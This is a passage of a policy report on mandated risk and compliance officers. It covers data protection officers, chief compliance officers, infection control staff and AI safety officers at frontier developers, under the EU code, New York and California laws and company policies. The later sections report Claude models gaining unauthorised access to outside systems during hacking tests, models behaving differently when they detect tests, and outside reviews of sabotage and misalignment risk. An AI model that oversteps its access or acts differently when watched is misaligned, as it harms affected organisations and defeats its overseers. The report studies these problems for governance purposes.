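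Germany's plan to drop its national duty to appoint a DPO would also weaken DPOs' protection from dismissal, because the strict German rule applies only where the law requires a DPO. Unless lawmakers change this, companies that choose to keep their DPO after the repeal could dismiss them for ordinary business reasons.

### Officers who check their own decisions

An officer with a secure job can still lack independence if their other work creates a conflict of interest. In the X-FAB case, the DPO of a German semiconductor company also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority, and he sued to keep the post.

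The CJEU held in 2023 that a DPO's other duties may not involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must judge this case by case. The CJEU also held that protection from dismissal cannot keep a DPO with a conflict of interest in office. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023) ruled against the DPO that June, five and a half years after his removal. It considered the role of works council chair too prominent to combine with a DPO's, but left open whether an ordinary member could do both jobs.

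Regulators have fined companies for much plainer conflicts. In September 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a subsidiary of an online retail group €525,000. The subsidiary's DPO was also the managing director of two sister companies that handled its customer service and orders, so he was supposed to check his own management. The authority had warned the company in 2021 and found the same person still in the post a year later (BlnBDI, *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer*, 2022). The fine was not yet final when it was announced. According to DataGuidance's figures, it made up nearly three-quarters of the total value of the authority's fines that year.

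Most of the other known fines are smaller. Belgium's authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 in 2020 (Ronco, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020, *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO*). The DPO there also ran audit, risk and compliance, so even a second job in oversight can create a conflict. A Polish company paid €2,700 for naming its chairman as DPO, according to the EDPB. Austria's authority fined a company €5,000 for appointing its managing director as DPO, with no set hours or budget for the role and no direct line to the supervisory board (Zunic Law, *CEO as Data Protection Officer?*). Norway is an exception, with a fine of 4 million kroner, or about €333,000 (WH Partners, *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*).

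A fine of a few thousand euros may cost less than hiring a separate DPO, so it is unlikely to deter a company that expects to escape notice. The Berlin case did lead the company to end the conflict of interest while the case was still open. But the authority punished the conflict and did not identify any misuse of data that an independent DPO would have prevented. These cases show that regulators can make a company change its DPO, but nobody seems to have checked whether the company then treated personal data any better.

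### Part-time and outsourced compliance chiefs

American investment advisers have more freedom, because the SEC lets their chief compliance officer (CCO) hold other jobs or work for an outside firm. SEC examiners have described the problems this can cause.

In a November 2015 risk alert, the SEC's examination staff reported on nearly 20 advisers and funds that had outsourced the CCO's job. Some of the CCOs seldom visited the firm and had little authority there. Some relied on generic checklists that missed the firm's risks, and one or more had so many clients that they seemed to lack the time to do the job properly. The better CCOs spoke to staff often and in person, and their firms' written policies were closer to what employees actually did. Annual reviews were more accurate when the CCO could choose which records to examine instead of relying on the firm to select them.

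A second alert, in November 2020, covered advisers' compliance programmes more generally. Examiners found CCOs with so many other duties that they spent little time on compliance, and firms that had grown a lot without adding compliance staff. Other firms kept their CCO from seeing important information, such as reports of unusual trades, or did not consult the CCO about decisions that raised compliance questions.

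These observations come from examiners who inspect such firms for a living, so the problem of the overstretched CCO is hard to dismiss. They are much weaker evidence that independence and resources make a CCO more effective. Neither alert reports how common each weakness was, and the examiners judged the quality of compliance programmes, not whether clients lost money. Firms that let an outside CCO look through any file may also have less to hide, so the access itself may not explain any better compliance. The SEC could learn more from its own records by comparing client complaints at advisers with full-time, part-time and outsourced CCOs, particularly before and after a firm switches from one arrangement to another.

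### Infection control in hospitals

The best evidence on resources comes from American hospitals. *The Efficacy of Infection Surveillance and Control Programs in Preventing Nosocomial Infections in US Hospitals* (Haley et al., 1985) tested whether programmes to prevent infections caught in hospital worked. Many hospitals had set up such programmes in the early 1970s, so the study could compare infection rates in 1970 with those in 1975 and 1976.

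Trained reviewers counted infections from the records of about 339,000 patients at 338 hospitals. This largely avoids the detection effect, because the count did not depend on how many infections each hospital's own staff had noticed. A hospital that looked harder for infections might have ordered more laboratory tests and so left more evidence in its records, but that would make its programme look worse than it was.

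Hospitals with the most effective programmes reduced their infection rates by 32%, while rates rose by 18% at hospitals without an effective programme. Few hospitals had all the necessary features, and the researchers estimated that infection control was preventing only about 6% of the infections patients would otherwise have caught.

The effective programmes had roughly one infection control nurse for every 250 beds, a trained doctor who took an active part, organised efforts to find and prevent infections, and a system for telling surgeons how many of their patients had developed wound infections. The 32% figure is for programmes with all of these features, so a hospital that hired the nurse but never told surgeons their results should not expect the same benefit. The study also cannot show what would have happened at a hospital with one nurse for every 500 beds and everything else in place.

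Hospitals also chose their own programmes. Haley and colleagues adjusted for differences among hospitals and among their patients, and looked at changes over time, so a hospital that had always been cleaner would not distort the result. But a hospital that became more serious about infections in 1972 might distort it, because it could have hired a nurse and also improved its hygiene in other ways.

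Later work has mostly concluded that one nurse per 250 beds is too few, but on different grounds. In 2002, a panel of infection control specialists surveyed by O'Boyle, Jackson and Henly recommended 0.8 to 1 specialist for every 100 occupied beds. Bartles, Dickson and Babade (2018) added up the work needed at one large American health system, including its clinics and other services, and arrived at one specialist for every 69 beds. In its 2016 guidelines, the World Health Organization kept one per 250 as a minimum but suggested that hospitals consider one per 100. It strongly recommended having an infection control programme, but rated the evidence for having one at all as very low in quality.

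These newer ratios reflect specialists' workload, which has grown because patients are sicker and reporting duties have expanded. They do not come from comparing infection rates at hospitals with different numbers of staff. The specialists on the panel also had some interest in recommending more specialists.

Hospitals are a favourable setting for such an officer because surgeons also want to prevent infections and usually welcome help. A DPO who objects to profitable tracking, or a CCO who questions a star trader, faces colleagues who gain from the violation. More staff would help these officers find problems but might do much less to get the problems fixed.

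### What a law could require

The table sets out the best evidence found for each feature.

| Feature | Link with outcomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High rank and pay for the officer, with an active board committee | Tail risk 5% to 13% lower at US banks | Cautious banks may choose both; the officer's share is unclear |
| Reporting to the board | Much smaller losses for bank shareholders in the crisis | Only seven such banks |
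| Enough trained staff | 32% fewer hospital infections | Part of a package; the ratio was not tested alone |
| Protection from dismissal | None measured | Rests on legal argument and interviews |
| No conflicting job | None measured | Fines show breaches of the rule, not harm |
| Full-time officer inside the firm | None measured | Examiners judged programmes, not harm to clients |

Reporting lines, job protection and bans on conflicting jobs are the easiest requirements to write into law, but two of the three have no outcome evidence. Staffing ratios are also easy to specify, but a sensible ratio for hospital beds is no guide to one for bank loans or personal data. Influence is harder to legislate. In the bank studies, banks that paid their CRO well or held frequent committee meetings did so voluntarily, so a bank that raises its CRO's pay because a regulator requires it may not listen to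 the CRO any more than before.

The weak-officer reply explains some of the null results better than others. It fits Californian employers who only had to write a name in a document, but it fits the Dodd-Frank study less well because the Federal Reserve's rules already set conditions on a CRO's experience, reporting line and pay. Only four banks in that study needed to add a CRO, so it cannot rule out that strong officers matter. But supporters cannot assume that a mandate with better conditions would have produced strong officers.

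## Which AI rules and company policies already name a responsible officer

A voluntary European code comes closest to requiring a risk officer at the companies that build the most capable AI models. American rules mostly let these companies decide who is responsible. New York's governor signed a requirement to designate senior staff, but the state dropped it three months later. A few developers have created such a post themselves, though its powers differ greatly from company to company.

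### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harms that only the most advanced models are likely to cause. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Code.

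Measure 8.1 requires a company that signs the Code to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. It separates four responsibilities and describes who could hold each:

1. **Oversight.** A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
2. **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks their own work creates, and assign parts of that job to the managers below them.
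3. **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer (CRO), carries out risk assessments and monitors how well the company is managing the risk. This executive must not also run research or product development.
4. **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The Code presumes that a company meets the measure if it assigns all four in this way. A company can also argue that a different arrangement works, so even a signatory does not strictly have to appoint a separate risk executive.

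This is the three lines model that banks use, with the board above it. The second item is a sensible safeguard against the licensing problem that Pernell and colleagues suspected at banks, where traders may have left risk to the CRO. Under the Code, the head of research still answers for research risks after the company appoints someone to monitor them. But bank traders were presumably responsible for their own trades too, so writing this down may not change how researchers behave.

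The monitoring executive would outrank most data protection officers (DPOs), because the Code places the job in the group that sets the company's strategy and runs its daily operations. The post is otherwise weaker than some older ones, because the measure gives the executive no power to stop a training run or a release, no special protection from dismissal, and no guaranteed reporting line to the board. A large American bank's CRO must report to the board's risk committee, and a large online platform in the EU can remove its head of compliance only if its management body agrees. For small and medium-sized developers, the Code does not repeat the ban on the executive also running research.

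Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to ensure that people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. Computing power is important at an AI developer because testing a model thoroughly can mean running it many thousands of times on chips that the research teams also want. The Code gives no figures, and AI has no equivalent of hospitals' staffing ratios for infection control.

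Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy "risk culture". One example it gives is that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. That would not clearly protect an executive who argued against a release in a meeting, told nobody outside the company and then lost their job.

A signatory's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, must describe how it has allocated these responsibilities. The signatory must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework. The AI Office should therefore be able to see whether a company's risk executive also runs research, but the public may get only a summary of the framework.

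Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. Companies that do not sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show how they do so. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

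The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaking the Act, which does not mention a risk executive, so the Commission would probably need to show more than that a company's head of research was also its risk monitor.

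### New York's one-line mandate

New York came closer to a legal requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to adopt a written safety protocol before releasing such a model, and the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

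The item was only part of a definition, but it had legal force. A protocol that did not designate anyone would not have met the definition, and a company that released a model without a valid protocol risked a fine of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation.

The mandate was still limited. The Act did not define "senior", set any duties beyond ensuring compliance, or guarantee the designated people staff or job security. A company could choose its head of research. It could also redact names from the public copy to protect employees' privacy, although the state attorney general could ask for a nearly unredacted version. With so few requirements for the role, the Act was closer to California's rule on workplace safety programmes than to the Federal Reserve's rules for CROs.

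Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article drops the duty to designate senior personnel. It instead requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how it handles ten matters, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This is less specific than the original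 duty, because a risk officer would count as such a practice, but so might a committee or a sign-off form.

Large developers must still file the names of a main contact and two backups, who will receive questions from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of developers but leave out these contact details. A developer that fails to file, or does not correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. The Act does not require the contacts to be senior, or to monitor compliance and advise managers as a DPO must.

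The amended Act may still make some risk officers more secure. If a large developer does not follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company could therefore face a penalty if its framework promises a risk officer and it leaves the post empty for a year. The risk is much lower if the framework promises only "appropriate governance", so cautious lawyers also have a reason to leave the officer out of it.

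The Department of Financial Services could also try to restore the officer through its power to write rules implementing the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department may seek the kind of leading role in AI that it has had in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report to the board in writing at least once a year. It is uncertain whether the department's power under the AI law is broad enough to add a similar post, since the legislature had just removed one.

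### California, Illinois and Congress

New York's amendments largely copied SB 53, the California law on frontier developers. Gluck (2026) compares the two laws in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their "internal governance practices" and allows fines of up to $1 million if they break their own frameworks, but it does not require them to file contacts with the state.

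Unlike the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 protects the people who would do a risk officer's work. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or another authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer must also give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and send monthly updates to the person who raised them. Gluck notes that the developer has the burden of proof if a dispute reaches court.

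SB 53's employee protections would almost certainly cover a risk officer, but they are narrower than a European DPO's because they apply to certain disclosures and not to the job as a whole. An officer who had reported nothing would have a weaker case if managers pushed them out for being slow to approve releases.

SB 53 does not require a responsible officer, partly because of its general approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives the state ways to check what they say. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has stricter checks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent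 audits, starting in 2028.

Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a large developer's framework to cover "internal governance practices", which is almost the same phrase the state laws use. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check every year whether the developer was following the framework.

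As a second check, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess whether their governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes these checks, a public register of developers and emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model, but does not mention a risk officer inside the company. The bill would create a new government post, Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

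The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which could include a named person with certain powers. But the bill would also stop states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passes the bill in this form, New York's regulator may lose the chance to require an officer, and the federal government would decide instead.

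| Rule | Status | What it requires inside the company | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 | Voluntary; in use since 2025 | Clear responsibilities for risk; an executive outside research and product is one way to comply | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Replaced | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | $10 million, then $30 million |
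| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Internal governance practices; three contacts for the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Internal governance practices; protection for risk staff who report dangers | $1 million per violation |
| H.R. 9925 | In committee when introduced | Internal governance practices, with federal minimum requirements to follow | $1 million per violation per day |

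### China and South Korea

Chinese law more often requires companies to name a responsible individual. A company that registers an algorithm with the national internet regulator, as providers of public chatbots generally must, has to identify a person responsible for the algorithm's security. Among broader laws, the Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to name someone responsible for network security, and the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that handle large amounts of personal data to appoint an officer responsible for it. Under the personal information law, regulators can fine the individuals directly responsible for serious violations up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000).

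These posts mainly cover data, networks and what a service shows the public. An officer who checks that a chatbot does not produce banned content might never check whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The personal fines also create the same risk seen in India and Russia, where governments could pressure a platform through its local staff.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a domestic agent. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Like New York's contacts, the agent mainly gives the government someone to deal with. A draft of the Act's implementing decree went further, requiring providers of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or lending, to publish the name and contact details of the person supervising the system.

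### What companies promise in writing

The American laws let developers write their own frameworks, so a risk officer's position depends heavily on what those frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

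One criterion was whether the company had an executive dedicated to managing risk. The median score was 0%. Anthropic, the only company to describe such a post in detail, scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on the criterion for involving internal auditors. The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision, or a veto, on steps such as pausing development.

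Governance was the area where the companies could most easily have improved by copying each other. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have got 75%, while the median company got 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap is so large because governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas some of the technical work on AI risk still has to be invented. Appointing a risk officer, for example, does not require a scientific breakthrough.

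The scores cover only what companies' documents say. OpenAI created the post of Head of Preparedness in 2023, but was not among the four companies credited with a risk executive or a related role. A company could also describe a powerful officer whose advice is ignored in practice. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. A high mark for the officer is also a poor guide to the rest of a framework. Cohere was among the four but had the lowest overall score, 8%, while Anthropic had the highest, 34%.

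The figures also describe frameworks at one point in time, and companies revise them often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, for example. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened companies' commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act should make it harder to weaken commitments quietly, because they require large developers to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

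### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, establishes the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and approves the training and release decisions the policy covers. The officer also reviews major contracts and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

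On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power than any of the older officers. The officer and the chief executive must agree that a model's safeguards are good enough, so the officer in effect has a veto. Before going ahead, they must share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

The policy also lets staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. The officer must promptly tell the board about any that pose a material risk of catastrophe. Complaints about the officer can go to directors instead.

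The weak point of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer role is its lack of independence. Sam McCandlish, a founder, was the first to hold the post. Jared Kaplan, another founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both had senior technical jobs, and founders usually own a lot of shares, so the officer stood to gain from the releases he had to approve. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out similar conflicts for data protection officers, and the EU Code's presumption of compliance applies only if the executive who monitors risk does not run research. Anthropic, which signed the Code, could meet that condition by giving the monitoring job to someone else, or could defend a different arrangement.

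When Anthropic published the October 2024 version, it reported some lapses from the previous year. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its tests. Some tests had also left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed little risk. A company that admits to small failures is probably keeping track of them, but outsiders could not tell from this list whether there had been larger ones.

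### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness leads the testing of new models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, and the planning of safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's officer, the Head of Preparedness works on this full time, but ranks lower in the company, within the safety systems department, and has less say over releases.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, decides. A committee of the board oversees the process and can overturn the decision. The Head of Preparedness can influence the recommendation but has no veto.

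The post has also changed hands often. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the preparedness team from its creation in October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later became Head of Preparedness, but he moved to other work in spring 2025 and was running recruitment by that summer. In late December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares. In February 2026, he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, would take it.

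While the post was vacant, OpenAI released GPT-5 and the advisory group kept reviewing models. The framework assigned the main duties to that group, so the company could reasonably reply that its safety process did not depend on one person, and the vacancy did not obviously break any written promise. If a developer had promised in its SB 53 framework to keep such a post filled, the same vacancy in 2026 could have led to a fine.

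## Would a named risk officer change decisions in AI labs?

Nobody appears to have compared frontier developers that have a risk officer with those that don't, and there are too few developers for a comparison to show much. The next best evidence comes from people who have done similar jobs at technology companies, and from checking how far AI labs resemble the banks, employers and data-handling firms that researchers have studied. Overall, an officer would probably be more useful for finding problems at a lab than at a bank, but less able to stop a release.

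### What AI ethics staff could and could not do

Large technology companies began hiring people to look after the ethics of their products well before any law mentioned AI risk. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed some of them for *Owning Ethics* and called them "ethics owners". Three common beliefs in Silicon Valley limited what these employees could do: that talented engineers can settle ethical questions themselves, that every problem has a technical fix, and that a company can be only as ethical as the market allows.

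Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most of the organisations acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or upcoming regulation. This matches what European data protection officers and Australian companies said about the fear of being caught.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and identified three things that weakened the influence of ethics staff. Product teams cared most about launch dates. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on because they had little formal power. Raising a concern was therefore personally risky, especially for employees from marginalised groups.

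A legal mandate would help with reorganisations more than with the other two problems. The news site Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut one of its ethics teams from about 30 people to seven and then disbanded it, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. A law requiring a named officer would have saved one post, but not necessarily the rest of the team.

These interviews are somewhat dated. They mostly concerned harms such as biased products, and none of the researchers measured whether the products improved. The closest account from a frontier developer comes from Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that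 safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one person's account, and he soon joined a competitor, but it suggests that a senior title and a public promise do not guarantee resources.

The most informative evidence from inside the labs for 2025 and 2026 is in developers' incident reports and outside reviews of their risk assessments.

### Rules the company writes for itself

A bank's CRO can tell a trading desk that it has exceeded its dollar limit, and a safety officer can point to a missing guard on a machine. An AI risk officer would have fewer rules this specific. Under California's SB 53, for example, the officer would mostly enforce the company's own framework.

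How much this weakens the officer depends on the framework's wording. If a framework says only that a model's safeguards must be "adequate" before release, the head of research can disagree with an officer who thinks they are not. If it instead says that the model must refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and the model refuses 97%, the officer can point to the result. The possible fines for breaking a published framework also strengthen the officer's argument.

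But the company can change the rule from 99% to 95%. The officer may well help draft the change, much as Edelman described in employment law. So where rules are clear, an officer is less useful at a lab than at a bank, at least until regulators set minimum standards.

### Incidents that stay hidden for months

A serious incident at an AI developer can go unnoticed because no one has read the records of what a model did. By contrast, everyone on a building site knows the same day when a roofer falls, and a bad loan usually shows up within a few years.

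Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have been online. In August, while assembling material for the evaluators at METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts and found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

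Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

An officer could not do this by reading transcripts. At one a minute, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts alone would take a full-time employee about 77 years. The officer would have to rely on automated searches, and could be most useful by deciding what they cover and testing whether they work. Testing them would still be hard. Suppose people read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the first scan had not flagged and found no incidents. They could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained one, but with about 472 million of those, the scan could still have missed as many as 472,000 incidents.

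An inside officer is more useful in AI labs than in the older fields because outsiders have little chance of finding hidden incidents without help. But hidden incidents also make a clean record weak evidence that the officer is effective, and there is no track record to learn from for the catastrophes that matter most. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes a reassuring test result less informative.

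### Expertise against independence

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that few people understand both AI and auditing, and that there are no established methods for auditing a frontier developer. Any new method could also become outdated quickly.

Someone with a background in compliance could check whether a required test took place and who approved the result. It is much harder to judge whether the test brought out everything the model could do. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out standard techniques for improving a model's performance, and spotting that problem required someone who knew those techniques.

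The founders who served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had that expertise but not independence. Banks have a milder version of this problem because many people outside any given bank understand loans, whereas most people who understand the newest frontier models work for the companies that build them. An officer is therefore less useful unless the law also provides for technical staff who report to the officer and not to the head of research.

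### Founders who can overrule

The best test so far of whether anyone inside a lab can restrain its leader took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

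A risk officer would have far less power than those directors. Many officer mandates rely on a reporting line to the board to protect the officer, but this doesn't help much if the board cannot enforce its own decisions. A bank's chief risk officer is in a better position because supervisors have long experience of examining banks and can act if the board will not. Frontier developers have had no equivalent supervisor for most of their history, so an officer is less useful there for now. Direct access to a regulator with the power to act would help more than further access to the board.

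Schuett is cautious about the episode because many details remain private, and does not claim that better internal checks would have changed the outcome. Better information might have helped the directors persuade employees, or the directors might have lost anyway.

### Competition and shares

Pausing a model's development would be extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether its safeguards are good enough have a strong reason to conclude that they are. Schuett adds that the people who build the model also run many of the tests, and that they may play down a worrying result without realising it.

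Bonuses can give bank traders a financial reason to resist a risk officer, so the problem is partly familiar. But many AI employees hold shares in a company whose value depends heavily on staying ahead of competitors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale may explain only part of their revolt against the dismissal, because loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation also mattered.

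An officer with $4 million in company shares who thinks a release should wait two months would lose $200,000 if the delay cut the share price by 5%. A law could forbid the officer to own shares, as Anthropic proposes for its outside evaluators, but the engineers who give the officer information would still own theirs.

The risk of financial loss gives an AI company a good reason to check a public demonstration, but a much weaker one to delay a model because it might help someone build a weapon. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023. Most of the harm from a weapon would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

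These pressures make someone whose main job is safety more necessary at an AI lab than at a typical employer, but also easier to override. Requiring every developer to employ a risk officer would impose the cost on all of them, but it would not make the officers equally strict. A company with a demanding officer could still fall behind one whose officer approves everything.

### The case for an internal auditor

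Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks developers also need someone to check the risk officer. Internal auditors report to the board, not to senior management. The risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Outside directors need this check because they work part-time and depend on executives for information.

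Schuett sees three benefits. Auditors could find weak practices, for example by checking how a developer chooses its tests, commissioning an outside team to attack its security, or sitting in on meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework. They could also give the board a more accurate view of the risks, and they could receive reports from an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but fears being fired for saying so. Handling the report inside the company would also keep sensitive technical details from spreading.

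Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. Audits add friction, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, even when the auditors are formally independent. The benefits also depend on having auditors who are able and willing to find problems. Schuett argues that these are reasons to design the audit function carefully and to use outside auditors as well. He also thinks developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary.

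The second limit is the most serious because the auditor was supposed to solve it. Managers who can capture a CRO may be able to capture an auditor too, although capturing both is harder. The evidence that internal audit works elsewhere is also mostly correlational. Studies have linked it to better fraud prevention and financial performance, but well-run companies probably have better auditors to begin with.

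*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices for labs trying to build human-level AI, including appointing a CRO and setting up an internal audit function. On average, respondents agreed that labs should adopt each one. About 98% agreed that labs should commission outside audits of their models and assess risks before release.

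This shows that a CRO is uncontroversial among such experts, but it is not evidence that one would change decisions. It is easy to agree with a list of sensible measures, and the survey did not make respondents choose between a CRO and, say, more money for testing.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what a developer's own assessment can miss. The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

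The next report, from February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had also seen unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report along those lines. So outside criticism can change at least what a developer writes.

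METR's October 2026 review covered a different claim, that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

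The difference between the two explanations matters for a release decision. A more capable successor with the same safeguards may also be safe if the safeguards are what make the current model safe, but it may not be if the current model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic's own staff presumably had access to those examples, so METR probably contributed independence more than information. A risk officer would have the same information but would lack that independence unless the law gave the post an unusual degree of it. METR's reviews are expert judgements, though, and do not show that Anthropic released a model it should have held back.

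### A false tip to the police

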